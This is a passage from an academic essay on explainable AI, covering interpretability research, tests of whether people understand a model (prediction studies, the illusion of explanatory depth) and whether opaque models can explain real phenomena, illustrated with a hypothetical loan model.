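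If mechanisms do vary between training runs, researchers have to decide which explanations to trust. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) proposes looking for what independently trained networks share, and describes a method for isolating the small part of each network's activity that is necessary and sufficient for a task. Researchers could then understand a family of networks without explaining the peculiarities or single outputs of each one.

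### Tracing one response in a language model

Researchers don't expect one formula to explain everything a language model writes, because it performs so many tasks. In March 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published a method for tracing how a model produces a single response. The team built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made of features that tend to correspond to recognisable ideas, and graphed which features activated which others on a given prompt. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features that led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

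That explains one output well, because it identifies an intermediate step and the intervention shows that the answer depended on it. But the team said that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured a small part of what the model was doing. Someone with a hundred such graphs would hardly understand the model, even if they understood those hundred responses fairly well. With the arithmetic network, by contrast, the general account came first.

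Some mechanisms lie between these extremes and serve many outputs. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes evidence that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism for many kinds of addition. The same parts work out ordinary sums, the month six months after August and the day five days after Wednesday. The mechanism works in tens rather than on a separate circle for months or weekdays. Once researchers have found it, they can explain a large class of answers without looking at most of them.

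The parts that researchers name in such accounts are simplifications. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* points out that when researchers speak of "the" feature for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, they are grouping several internal representations with slightly different contents. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also finds signs that several circuits can account for the same behaviour in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, as they can in tiny networks. The trace of a response may therefore be only one of several good accounts of it.

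### The case for understanding the whole system

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that no number of output explanations will produce an understanding of the model. They call the usual approach in XAI "divide-and-conquer", because researchers choose a method for each audience and situation. This approach has produced useful tools, including LIME and counterfactual explanations, but each gives one kind of information and the results remain unconnected. Similarly, an EEG measures the brain's electrical activity, and repeating it does not reveal the brain's structure.

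They want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by finding the working parts, what each does and how they fit together. They call the result a holistic explanation and distinguish it from a global one because it has to include the model's internal organisation. A chart of how the loan model's average score changes with income would be global, since it covers all applicants, but not holistic, since it would not mention h2.

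One example is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights important pixels would have highlighted the label but not shown why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internal workings found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and predicts similar ones with objects nobody has tried.

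Kästner and Crook discuss at length a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of an image classifier called InceptionV1. Olah's team sorted the units in its first five layers into families according to what they respond to, which resembles Gijsbers's classification of species. One family responded to curves. Tracing its connections back towards the input, the team found that simple edge detectors feed into detectors for lines and slight curves, which in turn feed into the curve detectors. This procedure uses about 50,000 weights but can be described in a few English sentences.

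They also considered whether the units detect particular curved objects rather than curves in general, and ruled this out by showing the network artificial curves with different colours and fillings. One of the researchers then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the description, and it responded to images much as the trained one did. Lillicrap and Kording had asked for this kind of evidence, saying that a useful description of a network would let people write such a network without training it.

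The work on InceptionV1 is impressive, but it covers only one part of the classifier. It does not explain why the model calls a given picture a dog, and it is far from a holistic explanation. Kästner and Crook accept that nobody needs to explain every weight in a model, and that an abstract description is sometimes enough. Their best examples therefore support a more modest claim than their conclusion, that understanding one mechanism can explain many outputs at once, including some that nobody has seen.

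They answer several objections to their programme. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, but its patterns may recur, in which case researchers need not study each weight separately. People may lack the concepts to describe what a network does, but scientists have often had to invent concepts. Biologists don't fully understand living things either, but networks are much easier to experiment on. They concede that knowing how a model works will not let researchers predict all its effects once people use it.

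The hardest objection is that companies release new models faster than anyone can analyze the old ones. Kästner and Crook reply that findings may carry over from one model to another, because networks that do difficult things efficiently should tend to do them in similar ways. McCracken and Moisescu-Pareja's work on clock arithmetic in small networks supports this, but the 30 small networks that needed groups of different sizes for the same task count somewhat against it.

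They also appeal to the European Union's AI Act, under which people overseeing a high-risk system should understand its relevant "capacities and limitations". This mostly requires knowing the function. A lender who knows that the loan model refuses everyone with a gap above 4 knows its main limitation, even if he doesn't know about h2. Knowledge of the computation becomes necessary when there are too many possible inputs to test, because the mechanism may be the only evidence of how the model will treat the untested ones.

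### What interpretability teams aim for

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a model to try to understand. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That goal is demanding, but it does not require explaining every output or fully accounting for the model's computation.

Neel Nanda, who worked out most of the arithmetic network by hand, went on to lead a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced that it had shifted over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability. It would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge its methods by their performance on measurable tasks. The change fits the 2023 paper, where Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis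 took a great deal of manual effort and that larger models would need automated methods.

Other researchers are still looking for a way to divide a model fully into parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method for breaking up a language model's weights, and tests the method by running it twice from different random starting points. If both runs find the same parts, that suggests the parts are real. A rival method, trained in its usual way, did much better on this test than the new one. The researchers also doubt that a single correct division exists, because networks can do the same thing in so many ways. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the whole field as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on basic concepts.

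The two aims would lead to different work even on the loan model. A pragmatic team would look for applicants whom the model treats strangely, find Ben, trace the fault to h2 and remove it. It could then stop without asking what h1 does or where the six unusual borrowers came from.

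## How to test whether a person understands a model

A team needs a way to tell whether a person understands a model, even if the goal is only to understand its faults. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) observe in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* that XAI aims to produce understanding, but researchers rarely study what understanding is. Páez suggested looking at whether people succeed in using a model. Speith and colleagues develop a similar idea into a list of abilities that researchers can test.

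### Understanding as six abilities

Speith and colleagues do not try to say what understanding ultimately is. They want a concept that XAI researchers can work with, and they set four criteria for it:

- it draws on research in the various disciplines that contribute to XAI;
- it covers the different kinds of understanding that different people need;
- researchers can measure it in experiments;
- it makes clear how understanding a system helps to secure things that society wants, such as fairness.

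They argue that abilities meet all four. Philosophers usually spell out "grasping" as a set of abilities, teachers judge pupils by what they can do with a lesson, and specialists in human factors ask whether an operator can say what is about to happen. From this research Speith and colleagues distil six groups of abilities, which we can apply to the loan model:

| Ability | What it involves | A task with the loan model |
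|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | knowing what a piece of information stands for | Say what Ana's score of 1 means for her |
| Assessing | judging when something about the system is inadequate | Say whether it is reasonable to refuse Ben |
| Predicting | anticipating what the system will do | Give the decision for an income of 8 and a debt of 3 |
| Intervening | changing the input or the system to get a chosen result | Get Ben his loan by changing his figures or the weights |
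| Explaining | saying what caused an output, or how the parts produce it | Say why Ana and Ben get the same score for different reasons |
| Designing | specifying a whole system that meets given requirements | Write down a network that approves every gap of 2 or more |

They draw these as a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining side by side. The order is only a tendency. For example, someone who knows nothing about lending might explain exactly how the model came to refuse Ben without knowing whether the refusal was sensible. Training a neural network does not count as designing, because a person can train one without being able to say how it works.

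Researchers had already tested most of these abilities in experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, asked people to choose between equally accurate classifiers that worked in different ways, which tests the ability to assess a model. Rok Piltaver and colleagues had people work out a decision tree's output and find which values would change it. Speith and colleagues know of no study that tests the ability to design a model, although the researcher who set the weights of a curve detector by hand did what such a test would require.

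The connection with fairness is the most useful part of the proposal. Suppose the hiring system has rejected April. To judge whether this was fair, she needs to be able to assess whether characteristics such as her race or sex influenced the result. An auditor checking the whole system needs to assess its statistics and predict whether it will keep meeting the standard. If it fails, a developer needs to be able to intervene. Requiring only that people "understand" the system would have obscured these different needs.

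One objection is that people can understand something without being able to show it. An engineer might know exactly which weight to change but be physically unable to do so. Speith and colleagues accept this, and reply that they wanted a useful concept rather than a definition. That seems right for XAI, since a hospital that relies on a doctor's understanding of a model needs evidence that the doctor understands it. But they leave open which tasks best capture each ability, and name this as the next question to study.

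### Questions of increasing difficulty

Ylikoski had reached a similar view in the philosophy of science. He argues that we judge whether someone understands something by whether they perform to the standard we have set, not by guessing at what is in their head. A person may well need a mental model of a thing to understand it, but we judge whether that model is correct by the performance. Performance also gives a rough scale of understanding. A clerk who knows how the loan model treats gaps up to 4 understands it less well than one who knows the whole band.

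Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose to turn this scale into a benchmark, a standard set of tests with scores. De Regt is one of them, and they start from his criterion, on which scientists either understand a phenomenon or do not. They replace it with a matter of degree. How well someone understands a phenomenon depends on how complete their information about it is, whether they can produce consistent explanations that fit the observations, and how many correct inferences they can make about what would happen in other circumstances. Each part has its own kind of question, and with the loan model the questions might be:

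- *What* score does an applicant need?
- *Why* did the model refuse Ben, rather than approve him as it would someone with a gap of 4?
- *What if* Ben's debt had been 5?

Barman and colleagues think that anyone who can answer the what-if questions should also be able to answer the why-questions, but not the reverse. The first claim is doubtful, because Ben's online form would let him answer every what-if question about applicants without showing him why the model decides as it does. Such a case could arise in their test, since they want to test people with their tools as well as alone. They keep why-questions in the test for a different reason, to give credit to people who are partway to understanding.

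They also distinguish two kinds of what-if question, using the example of a weight bouncing on a spring. Asking what would happen if the spring were stiffer changes a value inside the physicist's model, while asking what would happen if the spring broke brings in something from outside it. A lender could likewise ask its clerks what the model would do if h2 counted for less, and what would happen to its decisions if a recession cut everyone's income.

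Barman and colleagues would check whether a teacher has passed on understanding by testing the student before and after the teaching, with different questions on the same material. This replaces a proposal by Mario Krenn and colleagues, in which a referee tries to tell the student's explanations from the teacher's. A teacher and student who were equally wrong could pass that test. The before-and-after design fits XAI well, with the explanation method in the place of the teacher.

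Barman and colleagues proposed their benchmark but did not build it, and they called on scientists in each field to write the questions. Middlebrooks reports in *Does AI understand what it produces?* that in November 2025 de Regt was still exploring how to find a common measure for people and machines.

### How well explanations help people predict a model

XAI researchers have tested people's ability to predict a model's behavior more than they have tested harder abilities. Many build on two tests that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017. In a forward prediction test, a person predicts the model's output on an input. In a counterfactual test, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, and says what would have to change to get a different output. Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward test lets people see an explanation while they predict, and the explanation often reveals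 the output. LIME, for instance, shows its own estimate of the model's probability.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed tests to separate the effect of explanations from what people learn from examples alone. In their forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new inputs again. Any improvement should come from the explanations. The model was wrong on half the inputs, because otherwise someone who just knew the right answers would have seemed to understand the model. In their version of the counterfactual test, people saw an input and the model's output for it, then predicted the output for an altered version, first without explanations and then with them.

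Thirty-two undergraduates made 2,166 predictions about two models. One model classified film reviews as favourable or not, and the other predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students received one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchor (a rule that nearly guarantees the model's prediction), a series of edits that would reverse the prediction, a similar prototype, or a combination of all four.

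Without explanations, the students' accuracy was about 63% on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised their accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, and prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 10, each with a margin of error of 9. Hase and Bansal could not distinguish any other improvement from chance. They made 20 comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 will look like a success by chance alone, so two successes are modest evidence.

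In one example where explanations fell short, the model judged a review that began "A bittersweet film" favourable, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that verdict. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave no basis for predicting the verdict on the new version. The model judged that version unfavourable, and only 7 of 13 students predicted this after seeing explanations of various kinds.

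Results for images are similar. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Participants saw each photograph beside 12 similar ones from the network's training data, with the network's output for each of the 12. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12. People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1%. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than one extra correct prediction in 14.

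Both scores are also less impressive than they look. The network reported an animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, four of them wrongly, so anyone who answered yes every time would have scored 71%. Participants predicted the network's answer 79% of the time when it was right, 47% when it reported an animal that was not there, and 37% when it missed one. They expected it to be correct in 67% of cases, but it was correct in 43%. Many seem to have assumed that the network would report what they saw themselves.

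The maps did change what people said about the network. Of the features that participants with maps thought the network used, 84% were things a map could highlight, such as ears and legs. For participants without maps, the figure was 55%. So people with maps could talk about the network in more detail, but they predicted its behavior only slightly better.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the largest of the image studies, with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person completed three rounds of studying five images with the model's answers and then predicting its answers on seven new ones. Some saw no explanations, and others saw one of six kinds of attribution map. Another group saw maps unrelated to the model, to check whether any picture at all would make people pay more attention. Nobody saw explanations while predicting.

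There were three tasks. One used the biased classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the background. Another used a classifier that sorts leaves into two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. The last used photographs of two species of fox that a standard network often confuses. These are the percentages of correct predictions in the last round, for two of the six methods:

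| Task | No explanation | Unrelated map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9 | 61.4 | 84.1 | 78.0 |
| Leaves | 78.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
| Foxes | 58.8 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 61.4 |

Grad-CAM shades the regions of an image that did most to raise the score, and SmoothGrad averages the pixel slopes over many noisy copies. Colin and colleagues express usefulness as a ratio of accuracy with explanations to accuracy without. For Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves this is

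84.1 ÷ 62.9 = 1.34

so people who had seen the maps predicted the classifier about a third better. Several methods helped with the leaves too, though by less. On the foxes, none of the six did.

To find out why, Colin and colleagues first measured how faithful each map was by deleting the pixels it marked as important and seeing how far the model's score fell. More faithful maps were not more useful and, if anything, were slightly less so. The best clue was how alike the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. A map shows which part of an image affects the classifier's output, but not which feature of that part does. Shading the snow behind a wolf reveals that the classifier relies on the snow, but shading a fox's ears does not show whether their length, shape or colour mattered. The finding about faithfulness matters because XAI researchers often compare methods by such scores. Faithfulness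 may still be worth measuring, because an unfaithful map could mislead people, but it cannot replace testing people.

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) compared two styles of explanation in a case where people could not rely on what they already knew. An invented system advised people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Some participants read rules, such as that the system advises a higher dose when the temperature is above 26°C. Others read about a past situation in which the advice had been right. A third group got no explanation. After 18 situations, everyone predicted the advice in 30 new ones and said which factor had decided it. Participants who had read rules were better at naming the deciding factor, but neither style taught people to predict the advice. A researcher who asked only one of the two questions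 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

These studies, from 2020 and 2021, did not test models that explain themselves in conversation, as current language models do. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied a counterfactual test like Hase and Bansal's to such models. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly. Language models, including GPT-4, often did not give the answers that their explanations led people to expect. Explanations that people found plausible were no better guides to the models' answers, so a fluent explanation needs testing at least as much as a saliency map does.

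### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A model that people can predict might still mislead them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of flats in New York with a model's help. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same flats, and all versions of the model gave the same predictions for the ordinary ones, so only the presentation differed.

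For each flat, participants first guessed what the model would predict. People who saw the two-feature formula came closest. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. This fits Erasmus and colleagues' claim that a complete explanation can be too complex to give understanding, although eight features are few by the standards of machine learning.

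Participants then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who understood the short formula did not follow the model any more closely than those who saw a black box, even though its predictions were better than theirs. The last two flats tested whether people would correct the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it put far too high a price on a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices typical of the United States.

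Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they missed the odd layout. In another experiment, they added a note saying that the flat was unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. People who could see the formula also caught more mistakes when they had written down their own estimates before seeing the model.

In Speith and colleagues' terms, the two-feature formula improved participants' ability to predict but not their ability to assess, which it may have harmed. The philosopher Maya Krishnan has argued that researchers should stop trying to pin down words like "understanding" and work directly on what society wants from AI systems. The experiment partly supports her view, because a researcher who had tested only prediction would have recommended the visible formula to estate agents. Speith and colleagues reply that the same lack of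 understanding hinders many different goals, and that people know what to supply once the missing ability is named. Their reply fits this case well, because the note about the odd layout worked by supplying what the participants lacked, and knowing only that they had made bad estimates would not have suggested the note.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) separates comprehension, which includes being able to explain a claim and its limitations, from critical assessment, the ability to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. Someone with only comprehension could describe the flat-pricing model perfectly and still accept too high a price for the third bathroom.

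### When people think they understand and do not

Asking people whether they understand would be much easier than testing them. Hase and Bansal had students rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the combined explanations got the best ratings overall, but the combined ones raised accuracy on incomes by only 0.3 points. The researchers also checked whether students who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict correctly afterwards. For reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. They point out that this does not prove that ratings are useless, but it gives no reason to rely on them.

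In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the mismatch the illusion of explanatory depth. In their experiments, people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices after trying to explain them. Ylikoski describes four possible causes that Keil proposed, all of which seem likely to affect people who use XAI.

People confuse what they know with what they can read off an object in front of them, and an applicant can read a good deal off a chart of feature scores. They also mistake understanding something at one level for understanding the levels below. Someone who learns that brakes stop a car may feel that they know how brakes work, and someone who learns that a network uses the ears may feel that they know how it tells foxes apart. An explanation has no obvious end point, so it is hard to tell whether one's own is complete. People also seldom have to explain things,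 so they rarely find out that they cannot.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik, Malin Eiband and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in XAI. They gave people without technical training SHAP explanations of single predictions and left them to work out how the model behaved in general. As in Keil's work with devices, participants felt they understood the model less well once the researchers had examined their understanding.

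Trout took the unreliability of the feeling of understanding as a reason to give up the notion of understanding, but Keil did not. Keil's participants could find out that they had overrated their understanding, so his results are evidence against measuring understanding by self-report, but understanding could still be the goal.

However, they make the goal riskier to pursue. Ylikoski describes the sense of understanding as a signal that people know enough and can stop looking. A tool that produces this signal without the ability leaves its users worse off than if they had been told "we don't know", because they stop asking. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that people trust advice more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. If a lender gives clerks the rule "approve if the gap is at least 2", the clerks will be satisfied and won't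 look for cases like Ben's.

It may help to have people test themselves before they rely on their feeling of understanding, as participants did when they priced flats before seeing the model. Ylikoski suspects that giving explanations more often and more explicitly would improve people's judgement of their own understanding. But in 2009 he knew of no experiments on this, and studies of reading show that people do not easily learn to judge how much of a text they have understood.

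Understanding can be limited without being an illusion. Yu (2026) gives the example of Newton's mechanics, which gave physicists a valid causal understanding within its domain. Relativity extended the scope of physics without showing that earlier physicists had fooled themselves. Rozenblit and Keil identified an error people make about their own understanding, and the remedy is better calibration, meaning a closer match between how much people think they understand and how much they do. Suppose two clerks use the same loan rule, which holds only up to a gap of 4, and only one of them knows about that limit. Both give the same answers for every gap up to 4, but the clerk who thinks the rule holds everywhere has an illusion of understanding.

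Self-report is therefore still worth collecting, as long as researchers compare it with performance, because they need both to tell whether users overrate their understanding. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend measuring both, and they tested participants and asked them how well they thought they understood the system.

### Whether passing a prediction test is enough

Colin and colleagues say that we understand a model's rules if we can use the rules we have inferred to predict its output correctly. But a person could predict correctly by luck, especially when a model has only two possible outputs. Speith and colleagues reply that a lucky guess is not a prediction, and that a careful test will expose guessing by asking about a range of cases. For example, if the lender's clerks must predict at least 19 of 20 decisions correctly, someone tossing a coin would pass about once in 50,000 attempts.

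A clerk who has learned a pattern that is nearly right is much harder to catch. Take the rule "approve if the gap is at least 2", which agrees with the loan model on 92 of the lender's 100 applicants. If the lender drew its 20 test cases at random from applicants like these, the chance that a clerk with this rule would pass is

0.92²⁰ + 20 × 0.08 × 0.92¹⁹ ≈ 0.19 + 0.33 = 0.52

More than half of such clerks would pass, and none of them would know that the model turns away people like Ben. Adding more random questions helps only slowly. It works better to choose the questions deliberately, as Hase and Bansal did when they picked test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. The lender could do the same by including four applicants with gaps above 4. But whoever writes such a test must already know where the model behaves oddly, and with an opaque model, possibly nobody does.

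Memorising causes a similar problem. A clerk who had memorised the decision for every common pair of income and debt would predict well but might not have noticed that only the gap between them matters. He would do worse on new and unusual cases, because he has no memorised decisions for them. Results also depend on what people may use during the test. Anyone with the weights and a calculator can predict the loan model perfectly by doing the arithmetic. Hase and Bansal did not let students look back at the examples during the forward test, and some complained that they could not remember what they had learned. Colin and colleagues let people consult the examples, so that a poor memory would not look like a lack of understanding. The less people may look up, the more they need a short rule to do well, and a short rule is much of what people want from understanding.

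Failing a test doesn't always show a lack of understanding, either. Ylikoski treats the ability to anticipate what a thing will do as only one of several criteria for understanding, and Hubert and Malfatti (2023) argue in *Towards Ideal Understanding* that even ideal understanding need not include making novel predictions. Someone who knows what a network's training rewards and how its layers are connected understands something about it, but would do badly on the fox photographs.

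In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart ties understanding to skills, which differ from other abilities because people can learn them, use them for particular tasks, and have some control over when to use them. The idea of control fits the nearly right rule well, because a clerk who knows when to stop applying the rule has more than a habit. A test can check for this by letting her answer "I don't know". Most of the experiments here forced an answer to every question. Hase and Bansal did this for a good reason, to avoid favouring explanations that cover only a few inputs, but forcing answers hid the difference between people who know a rule's limits and people who don't.

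No test of outputs alone can show which of two equivalent accounts a person has in mind. A clerk who knows the band from 2 to 4 and an engineer who knows h1 and h2 will give the same answer for every applicant. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask about changes to the model itself, such as what would happen to Ben if the score subtracted h2 once instead of twice. The engineer can work out that Ben's score would be 5 − 2 = 3 and that he would get his loan. The clerk cannot, but he doesn't need to if the lender only needs him to answer applicants' questions.

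## Whether a model that is not understood can help us understand the world

A person can understand a model thoroughly without learning much about the world from it. A clerk who passes every test on the loan model knows what the lender will decide, but she may know very little about borrowers. The model learned its upper limit from six unusual loans, which are poor evidence about wealthy borrowers in general. Scientists, by contrast, often have a network that predicts the weather or a disease very well but that nobody understands, and they want to know whether it can still help them understand what it predicts.

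The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists face a trade-off between models that predict well and models that give understanding. She compares a simple 1986 formula that estimates arm movements from motor cortex activity with a 2012 neural network that does a similar job. The network is accurate, but its equations would be much harder to follow even if written out. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, agree that more accurate models may be harder to understand. But they deny that this difficulty shows how much a model can teach us about the brain, since a complicated model may take a lot of work to interpret and still reveal more than a simple one. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) similarly distinguishes how easily someone can compute or approximate a model from the model's scientific content.

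This distinction is sound, but it doesn't say what makes a model informative about the world if not its clarity.

### Evidence for the link

Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that whether a model helps us understand a phenomenon depends on the evidence connecting the two. Scientists often ignore how a program works. To compute 5!, a program can keep a running product (1, 2, 6, 24, 120), or it can break 5! into 5 × 4!, then 4! into 4 × 3!, and so on, and multiply on the way back. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials doesn't need to know which method the computer follows. Schelling designed his model of segregation with coins on a checkerboard, but it can also run on a computer, and someone who wants to understand segregation doesn't need to know which version produced the result.

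Schelling's model showed only that mild preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation because it identifies a possible cause, whereas a how-actually explanation identifies the real one. Tests in the early 1990s provided limited evidence that such preferences do contribute to segregation in real cities. If the tests had shown that racism caused all of it, the model would have explained no actual segregation, even though people understood its rules. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents. She holds that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding the world with a neural network.

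She supports this by comparing three networks that are about equally opaque:

| Network | Evidence that links it to the phenomenon | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| One that identifies melanoma from photographs of moles | Doctors know a great deal about how moles look when they are cancerous | Why a mole is suspicious and a doctor should take a sample |
| Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records | Partial, because nobody knows why many of these diseases develop | Possible connections that researchers could investigate |
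| One that guesses sexual orientation from photographs of faces | Very little, and some evidence points the other way | Almost nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

Researchers at Mount Sinai trained Deep Patient on the records of more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 78 medical problems. It predicted some of them, such as schizophrenia, better than competing models. But one of its developers, Joel Dudley, said "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. The developers suspected that because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, how often patients were tested did not help predict who would develop it. This suggests that for other diseases the model relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.

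The model of sexual orientation used pictures from dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it correctly identified which of two men was gay in 91% of cases, and which of two women in 83%. Its developers presented this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But they also reported that the model relied on grooming and on how people pose for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

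Sullivan rightly concludes that opacity does not explain why we learn different amounts from the networks, since they are equally opaque. But opacity could still reduce what we learn from all of them, just as tiredness could lower the marks of three equally tired students who score differently. The melanoma network also provides less understanding than it seems to. A mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, not its cause, so the network helps doctors understand why they should act but not why the cancer developed.

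### How something could work and how it does

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart recalls that he and Tim Räz had objected that Sullivan does not consider how-actually explanations, which one needs to understand why something happened. They also doubt that her own examples provide how-possibly explanations. Sullivan holds that Deep Patient explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records. Räz and Beisbart reply that this is a fact about prediction and doesn't describe even a possible way for someone to develop schizophrenia.

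They also reject the comparison with factorials. A climate scientist can ignore how a program calculates factorials because she knows exactly which function it computes. Nobody can state the function computed by a network that reads handwritten digits. Even if each picture has only 28 × 28 pixels, all black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible pictures, and no short rule covers them.

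Their most important objection is that understanding a model and establishing its link to the world are not independent. A network may predict well because of some accident in its data. To check, researchers have to learn which features it uses, which improves their understanding of the network and also changes how far they should trust its link to the world. Sullivan partly accepts this. She relies on saliency maps to reveal bad features, and says that a model gives little understanding if we know only its inputs and outputs. Her later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, moves closer to her critics by arguing that scientists need more transparency when a mistaken conclusion would do more harm.

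Beisbart also finds the idea of link uncertainty ambiguous. There may be strong evidence that a network tracks correlations accurately, and so little link uncertainty in that sense, even if nobody knows whether the network contains an explanation of anything. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, says that the real obstacle is "mechanism uncertainty", meaning that scientists do not know what causes the dependencies a network has found. She regards such networks as phenomenological models, which are well supported by evidence but do not specify the mechanism. Boyle's law was like this before the kinetic theory of gases, because people could test it but it did not explain why gases behave that way.

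Sullivan asks for evidence that the causes a model identifies operate in the world, so on a strict reading her link uncertainty already includes mechanism uncertainty. Jensen's term is still useful because it keeps readers from mistaking a record of accurate predictions for evidence about causes.

### Why two good checks are not enough

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, ask what happens if both the model and the explanation are as good as possible. Their argument has five steps:

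1. Reliability compares a model's predictions with what happens. If they match, scientists have a reason to believe the predictions.
2. Faithfulness compares an explanation with the model. If they match, scientists know what the model relies on.
3. Scientists who use XAI to study the world want to know something else, namely the structure of a phenomenon, which means how its causes and mechanisms are organised.
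4. Neither comparison takes that structure as an input. Two models with the same outputs can differ in whether they work as the phenomenon does, and both can be perfectly reliable and have perfectly faithful explanations.
5. Therefore no way of combining the two checks, and no improvement in either, can establish how the phenomenon works.

Let f be the phenomenon, h the model, and g = E(h) the explanation that a method E produces from the model. Reliability depends on the outputs of f and h, and faithfulness depends on g and h, so neither depends on the inner workings of f.

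Oh and Jin illustrate this with three cases, each harder to detect than the last. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the image and on the markers that label the patient's left and right sides. The maps were faithful, since swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The maps did not distinguish the markers from signs of disease in the lungs, so the researchers had to know something about X-rays to see the problem.

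Testing at new hospitals would not help if the misleading feature went with the disease everywhere. Suppose that radiographers always position sick patients differently from healthy ones, and compare a model that detects the disease with one that detects the position:

| Patient | Model that detects the disease | Model that detects the position | Does such a patient turn up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, in the usual position for sick patients | sick | sick | yes |
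| Healthy, in the usual position for healthy patients | healthy | healthy | yes |
| Sick, in the usual position for healthy patients | sick | healthy | no |

The models make the same prediction for every patient the researchers can find, so more data of the same kind will not help distinguish between them. Researchers would need a patient for whom the predictions differ, which they could get by adding signs of disease to an image of a healthy patient or by finding a ward that positions everybody alike. Both methods require knowledge about the disease or the hospital that researchers cannot get from the model. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this problem is normal where machine learning does best, on data with many indirect measurements, because many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same relationships in such data.

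In the last case, the model relies on nothing misleading and predicts every outcome correctly. Suppose borrowers with gaps from 2 to 4 always repay and everyone else defaults. A program that compares the gap with 2 and 4 would predict this perfectly, and so would the loan model with h1 and h2. Each has a faithful explanation, but the explanations describe different calculations, and neither explains why a borrower with £50,000 to spare would default. Perhaps people with so much money apply for loans only when they are in some trouble that the form doesn't cover. If one of the calculations resembled what happens to borrowers, a researcher who believed it would be right by luck, since she would have had equally good reasons to believe something false if she had used the other model.

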